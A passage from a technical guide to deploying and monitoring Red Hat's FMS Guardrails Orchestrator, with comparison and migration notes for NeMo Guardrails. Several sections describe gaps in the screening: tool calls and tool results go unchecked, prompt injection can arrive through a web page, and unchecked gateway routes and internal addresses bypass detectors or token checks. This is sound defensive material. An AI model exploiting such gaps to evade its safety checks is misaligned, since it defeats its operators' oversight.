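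*ADR 005* does not set the same rule for chat requests. An operator can test an installed version by stopping one detector and sending a chat message. If an answer comes back, the application needs another way to detect that a check did not run.

Answers without text are a larger gap in the screening. A language model that can use software tools sometimes replies with only a tool call, a structured instruction such as "look up the order for this email address". Under *ADR 005*, the output detectors read only the text of an answer. If no answer has any text, the orchestrator skips the output check and adds a warning. The application should check for that warning before running the tool.

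As designed, the warning does not appear when an answer contains both text and a tool call, even though the detectors check only the text. An application can have each tool call checked by sending its contents to `/api/v2/text/detection/content` before running the tool. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a similar endpoint in that product that can check the data passed to and from tools.

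After a tool runs, the application normally adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. But the developer of Red Hat's voice agent found that the orchestrator rejects messages with the role `tool`, which OpenAI's format uses for these results. So the agent could request a tool through the orchestrator but could not continue the conversation afterwards.

The developer's solution was to have the agent send the customer's latest message through the input detectors, work with its tools without guardrails, and then check the finished reply. This also avoids false alarms on the agent's own instructions, which the prompt-injection detector had flagged because they warned the model about prompt injection. But an attack hidden in a tool's result, such as a web page containing instructions for the model, would reach the model unchecked.

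The final check also needed a workaround, because the chat endpoint's output detectors examine only what the model writes in response to the current request. To check an existing reply, the developer submitted it as a user message and ran input detectors on it. If the detectors find nothing, the orchestrator forwards the reply to the model, which generates an unneeded response. Sending the reply to `/api/v2/text/detection/content` would run the same detectors without the extra model call.

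## Deploying it on Red Hat OpenShift AI and deciding whether to adopt it

Once the language model and detectors are running, an administrator can install the orchestrator with two short files. Deciding whether to adopt it is harder because Red Hat plans to deprecate it.

### Installing the orchestrator

Red Hat's procedure requires cluster administrator rights, OpenShift's `oc` command-line tool and a language model in the same namespace (the part of a cluster reserved for one project). The administrator must also set the TrustyAI component to `Managed` and configure KServe, the component that serves models, to use `RawDeployment` mode with `Headed` services.

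The first file is the ConfigMap, which registers the model and the detectors. This example has the built-in detector and a HAP classifier:

```yaml
kind: ConfigMap
apiVersion: v1
metadata:
  name: shop-orchestrator-config
data:
  config.yaml: |
    chat_generation:
      service:
        hostname: llm-predictor
        port: 80
    detectors:
      built-in-detector:
        default_threshold: 0.5
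        chunker_id: whole_doc_chunker
        type: text_contents
        service:
          hostname: "127.0.0.1"
          port: 8080
      hap:
        default_threshold: 0.5
        chunker_id: whole_doc_chunker
        type: text_contents
        service:
          hostname: hap-detector-predictor
          port: 80
```

The built-in detector always has the address shown here because it runs in the orchestrator's own pod.

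If a service needs a token, an `api_token` entry names the environment variable that holds it, which keeps the token itself out of the file. A `tls` section can list certificates for HTTPS connections. The optional `passthrough_headers` section lists the request headers that the orchestrator forwards to the other services. Forwarding `authorization` lets the orchestrator reach protected services with the caller's token, but detectors may receive that token too, so operators should register only detectors they trust.

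The second file is the custom resource, which refers to the ConfigMap by name:

```yaml
apiVersion: trustyai.opendatahub.io/v1alpha1
kind: GuardrailsOrchestrator
metadata:
  name: shop-guardrails
  annotations:
    security.opendatahub.io/enable-auth: "true"
spec:
  orchestratorConfig: shop-orchestrator-config
  enableBuiltInDetectors: true
  enableGuardrailsGateway: false
  replicas: 1
```

The administrator applies the files in that order, checks that the pods are running and queries the health endpoint:

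```bash
oc apply -f configmap.yaml -n shop
oc apply -f orchestrator.yaml -n shop
oc get pods -n shop
HEALTH=$(oc get routes shop-guardrails-health \
  -o jsonpath='{.spec.host}' -n shop)
curl -i https://$HEALTH/health
```

According to Red Hat, a `200 OK` response means that the detectors and the generation server are working normally. It does not show whether the detectors classify text correctly, so the administrator should also send each detector a harmless text and a harmful one.

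An HTTPS connection to the model is also worth testing early. The developer of Red Hat's voice agent found that the orchestrator crashed when it connected over HTTPS to a model on a shared platform, and had to put a proxy server between the two.

### Generating the configuration with autoConfig

Administrators can have the TrustyAI operator write the ConfigMap. They put a label on each detector service and replace `orchestratorConfig` in the custom resource with an `autoConfig` block:

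```yaml
autoConfig:
  inferenceServiceToGuardrail: llm
  detectorServiceLabelToMatch: shop-detector
```

The operator then looks in the namespace for services labeled `shop-detector: 'true'` and registers them as detectors. It also finds and mounts the credentials for HTTPS connections and sets up authentication header forwarding. These are the easiest parts to get wrong when writing the configuration by hand.

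The generated file changes when labeled detectors are added or removed. This is convenient in a test project, but in production anyone who can label services in the namespace could add a detector that receives users' messages. A handwritten file changes only when somebody edits it, and an administrator can review each edit. autoConfig searches only the namespace, so administrators also need to write the file themselves if the model or a detector is outside it.

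The two methods can be combined, because a handwritten configuration takes precedence over a generated one. If the gateway is enabled, the operator also generates a template for its routes. Administrators need to check this template before using it, because the generated routes may have no working detectors. They can edit the template, and if they delete it, the operator creates a new one.

### What enable-auth protects

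When the `enable-auth` annotation is `"true"`, callers need a token to use the routes to the orchestrator, the gateway and the built-in detectors. Red Hat gives the header as `Authentication: Bearer`, but this is probably a mistake, because the standard HTTP header is `Authorization`, which Red Hat uses in its NeMo examples.

The annotation does not cover the language model's own address or detectors that run as separate services. In one of Red Hat's examples, the HAP and prompt-injection detectors have their own routes, which need separate protection.

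Programs inside the cluster may also be able to avoid the token check. The voice agent reached its NeMo server through an internal address that bypassed the token-checking proxy, and the orchestrator uses the same kind of proxy. Administrators who need to control internal traffic should therefore add network rules. Even a caller with a valid token can avoid all detectors by choosing an unchecked gateway route.

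### Hardware for a small installation

Red Hat's *Deploy a privacy-focused AI assistant* is a ready-made demonstration of a healthcare chatbot. It runs Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small language model, with the orchestrator and detectors for personal data, hate and profanity, prompt injection and gibberish. Red Hat lists two sets of hardware figures without explaining the difference:

| Resource | General requirements | Minimum requirements |
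|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory | At least 24 GiB | One Nvidia processor with 24 GiB |
| Processor cores | At least 12 (4 for the model, 8 for the detectors) | At least 8 |
| Main memory | At least 24 GiB | At least 16 GiB |
| Storage | 10 GiB | 5 GiB |

Only the language model needs the graphics processor, so a company that already runs a model mainly needs ordinary processor cores and memory for the detectors. In the example with separate routes, Red Hat gives each detector one core and 2 GiB of memory. That may be enough for a trial, but neither guide states how many requests the hardware can handle. A larger language model or a generative detector such as Granite Guardian 8B would need more graphics memory.

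Red Hat tested the demonstration on OpenShift AI 2.23.0, and some of its instructions may not suit newer versions. For example, the demonstration requires OpenShift Service Mesh 2, while Red Hat's newer instructions for using the orchestrator with OGX include uninstalling Service Mesh 2.6.7 or later.

### Monitoring the detectors

The installation sends its metrics to Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system. Red Hat documents four counters for each detection function:

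| Counter | What it adds up |
|---|---|
| `trustyai_guardrails_requests` | Requests to the function |
| `trustyai_guardrails_detections` | Requests that led to a detection |
| `trustyai_guardrails_errors` | Requests without a usable result because of an internal error |
| `trustyai_guardrails_runtime` | Total running time in seconds |

If a detector's counters grow by 10,000 requests, 300 detections and 250 seconds of running time in one day, the detector flagged 3% of requests (300 ÷ 10,000) and averaged 25 milliseconds per request (250 ÷ 10,000). Because the counters are cumulative, operators should compare their growth over the same period, not their totals since installation.

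The 3% flag rate does not measure accuracy, because the counters do not record which texts were actually harmful. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 texts were attacks. One detector might flag 90 attacks and 210 harmless texts, while another flags 10 attacks and 290 harmless texts. Both flag 3% of the texts, but the first catches 90% of the attacks and the second only 10%.

An operator can estimate the share of false alarms by reading a sample of flagged texts. Missed attacks are much harder to find by sampling. The better detector in this example missed 10 attacks among 9,700 unflagged texts, so a random sample of 100 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Sending the detector known attacks and counting how many it misses is more efficient.

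The flag rate is still useful for noticing changes. A sudden fall to zero may mean someone has changed a threshold or disconnected a detector, and a sharp rise may come from an attack or a new kind of harmless message. Growth in the error counter needs prompt attention because some texts may be going unchecked. The counters are labeled by detector but don't separate inputs from outputs, so a detector that checks both has one combined flag rate.

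A few requests can also be very slow even when the average is 25 milliseconds. To find them, operators can use OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording the path and timing of individual requests. They should check the name of the setting that turns on tracing, because Red Hat's reference table uses `enableTraces` but its example uses `enableTracing`.

### Releases, integrations and evidence of use

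An early version of Red Hat's installation guide labels the orchestrator a Technology Preview, which means customers can test it but Red Hat does not recommend it for production. Red Hat Research Quarterly lists it as available in OpenShift AI 2.19 and later. By June 2026, the developer of Red Hat's voice agent described it as generally available, Red Hat's term for features that are ready for production.

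In OpenShift AI 3.0, Red Hat added a Technology Preview that connected the orchestrator to the Llama Stack server. According to its *Technology Preview features*, Red Hat renamed the server OGX in the first early-access release of version 3.5.

Two integrations come from outside Red Hat and IBM. LiteLLM's connector can call either the orchestrator or a single detector server. It can run the check before, during or after the model call, and by default it blocks a request when a detector finds something. Alauda includes the orchestrator in its platform, Alauda AI, but the company now also documents the alternative in *NeMo Guardrails*.

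These integrations show that other developers thought the orchestrator was worth connecting to, but not how many organizations use it. There appear to be no published customer case studies, installation counts or traffic figures. Red Hat's voice agent and healthcare assistant are demonstrations. Achintalwar and colleagues' account of IBM's internal laboratory is evidence only about the detectors, not the orchestrator. A company that wants proof of reliability at its own scale should ask Red Hat for reference customers or run a load test.

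### Red Hat's change of course

In the documentation for OpenShift AI 3.5, Red Hat calls the orchestrator legacy, says it "will be deprecated in a future version" and tells users to choose NeMo Guardrails, an open-source project from Nvidia. A deprecated feature usually still works, but its supplier intends to remove it. The orchestrator was not yet deprecated in the early-access releases of 3.5, since Red Hat's *Support removals* does not list it among the deprecated features.

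The legacy label is recent. The introduction to Red Hat's version 3.3 guide, *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails*, does not include it. NeMo Guardrails entered OpenShift AI as a Technology Preview in version 3.3 and became fully supported in 3.4, according to Red Hat's *New features and enhancements*.

The connection through OGX may disappear first, because Red Hat deprecated OGX's Safety and Shields APIs and their providers in the first early-access release of 3.5. Applications that call the orchestrator directly, rather than through an OGX shield, do not depend on those APIs.

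Red Hat has not explained the decision in its documentation. It comes closest to giving a reason when it says that NeMo provides "more reliable and consistent safety checks" in Gen AI Studio, the part of OpenShift AI where users try out models, but it gives no measurements. Support for AI agents is a likely motive, because Red Hat's post about version 3.5 focuses on agents that query databases and call other software. Red Hat also sells a joint product with Nvidia, which may have made NeMo more attractive.

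Red Hat announced the final release of 3.5 on September 10, 2026, in a post that promotes NeMo Guardrails and does not mention the orchestrator. *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Geada, 2026), published a day earlier, gives installation instructions for NeMo. Red Hat does not appear to have published release notes for version 3.6 or a date for removing the orchestrator.

All of this concerns Red Hat's product. The open-source orchestrator is a separate project led by IBM, and its license lets anyone keep using and modifying it. It is unclear whether IBM is still investing in it. Before running it without Red Hat's support, a company should check the repository for recent releases, security fixes and replies to bug reports.

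### How NeMo Guardrails differs

The TrustyAI operator manages both systems, and both can check text with or without calling the language model. They differ mainly in where the checks run and how much logic the people deploying them can add.

| Feature | FMS Guardrails Orchestrator | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Rust | Python |
| Where checks run | In detector services outside the orchestrator | Inside the NeMo server or in external services |
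| Order and logic of checks | Fixed in the ConfigMap | Programmable in Colang |
| Checks on tool calls at the gateway | None documented | Through the MCP Gateway, as a Technology Preview |
| Status in OpenShift AI 3.5 | Legacy | Recommended |

Colang is NeMo's language for describing what should happen during a conversation. In one of Red Hat's examples, a Python function counts the words in a message. The Colang flow stops messages of more than 100 words and asks the user to shorten them, while messages of 81 to 100 words get a comment but still go through. With the orchestrator, a custom detector could count the words, but the application would have to decide whether to stop the message or let it through with a comment.

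NeMo can also replace personal data with `[MASKED]` before the text reaches the model or the user. Its supported personal-data detectors recognize people's names and locations, which the orchestrator's built-in patterns do not. Red Hat supports 29 ready-made checks in NeMo, 13 of which need neither a language model nor an external service. Red Hat has removed checks that depend on paid third-party services, and customers do not need an Nvidia subscription.

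Tool calls are the clearest difference for companies that build agents. The MCP Gateway passes agents' requests to tools over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. NeMo can inspect this traffic at the gateway, so developers do not have to add the same checks to every agent. For example, if a malicious prompt led an agent to send a destructive database command, the gateway could block the command.

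The gateway checks that intercept malicious tool calls are not ready for production. Red Hat's own post describes them as a Technology Preview, and they require extra networking software and plugins. Pipeline's *Red Hat AI 3.5 Delivers Enterprise-Grade Safety and Observability*, a copy of Red Hat's announcement, presents the interception as part of the release without mentioning its preview status.

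Red Hat warns that NeMo's chat endpoint may change or drop parts of a request or of the model's response. For tool calling, it suggests calling the model directly and sending the messages separately to NeMo's checking endpoint. That endpoint accepts tool results, which the orchestrator's chat endpoint rejected in the voice agent. But the application again has to make sure that every check happens.

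The checking endpoint's sample responses also contain less detail than the orchestrator's. They show which check blocked a message, but not the position of the offending text or a score. An application that highlights flagged words for a human reviewer would need another way to find them. No published test appears to compare the two systems' speed or accuracy with the same detectors.

### Choosing for new and existing installations

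A new installation on OpenShift AI should normally use NeMo Guardrails, because Red Hat is adding its new features to NeMo and an application built on the orchestrator now would probably need to be migrated later. The orchestrator remains a reasonable choice for a short project that needs exact spans, or for a company prepared to maintain the open-source version itself.

Existing installations do not need to be replaced urgently, because Red Hat still documents the orchestrator in version 3.5. Operators should read the release notes before each upgrade and avoid adding new dependencies on the orchestrator. Those who use OGX shields should migrate first, either to NeMo or, temporarily, to direct calls to the orchestrator.

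To migrate to NeMo, a team has to change the address its applications call, update code that reads `detections` and `warnings` to handle NeMo's different response format, and recreate the thresholds and routes. NeMo can hold several configurations, such as a strict one and a lenient one, and an application selects one with the `config_id` field in its request. Before switching, operators can send the same sample texts to both systems and investigate every case where the decisions differ.

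A detector written for the detector API can still be used without the orchestrator, since LiteLLM and other programs can call it directly. To use it with NeMo, a developer can write a Python function that sends the text to the detector and returns whether NeMo should block it. This is necessary because none of the 29 ready-made checks that Red Hat supports in NeMo is a general connector for this API. The detector's model and code can stay the same, but the function must apply the score threshold and handle cases where the detector fails to respond.
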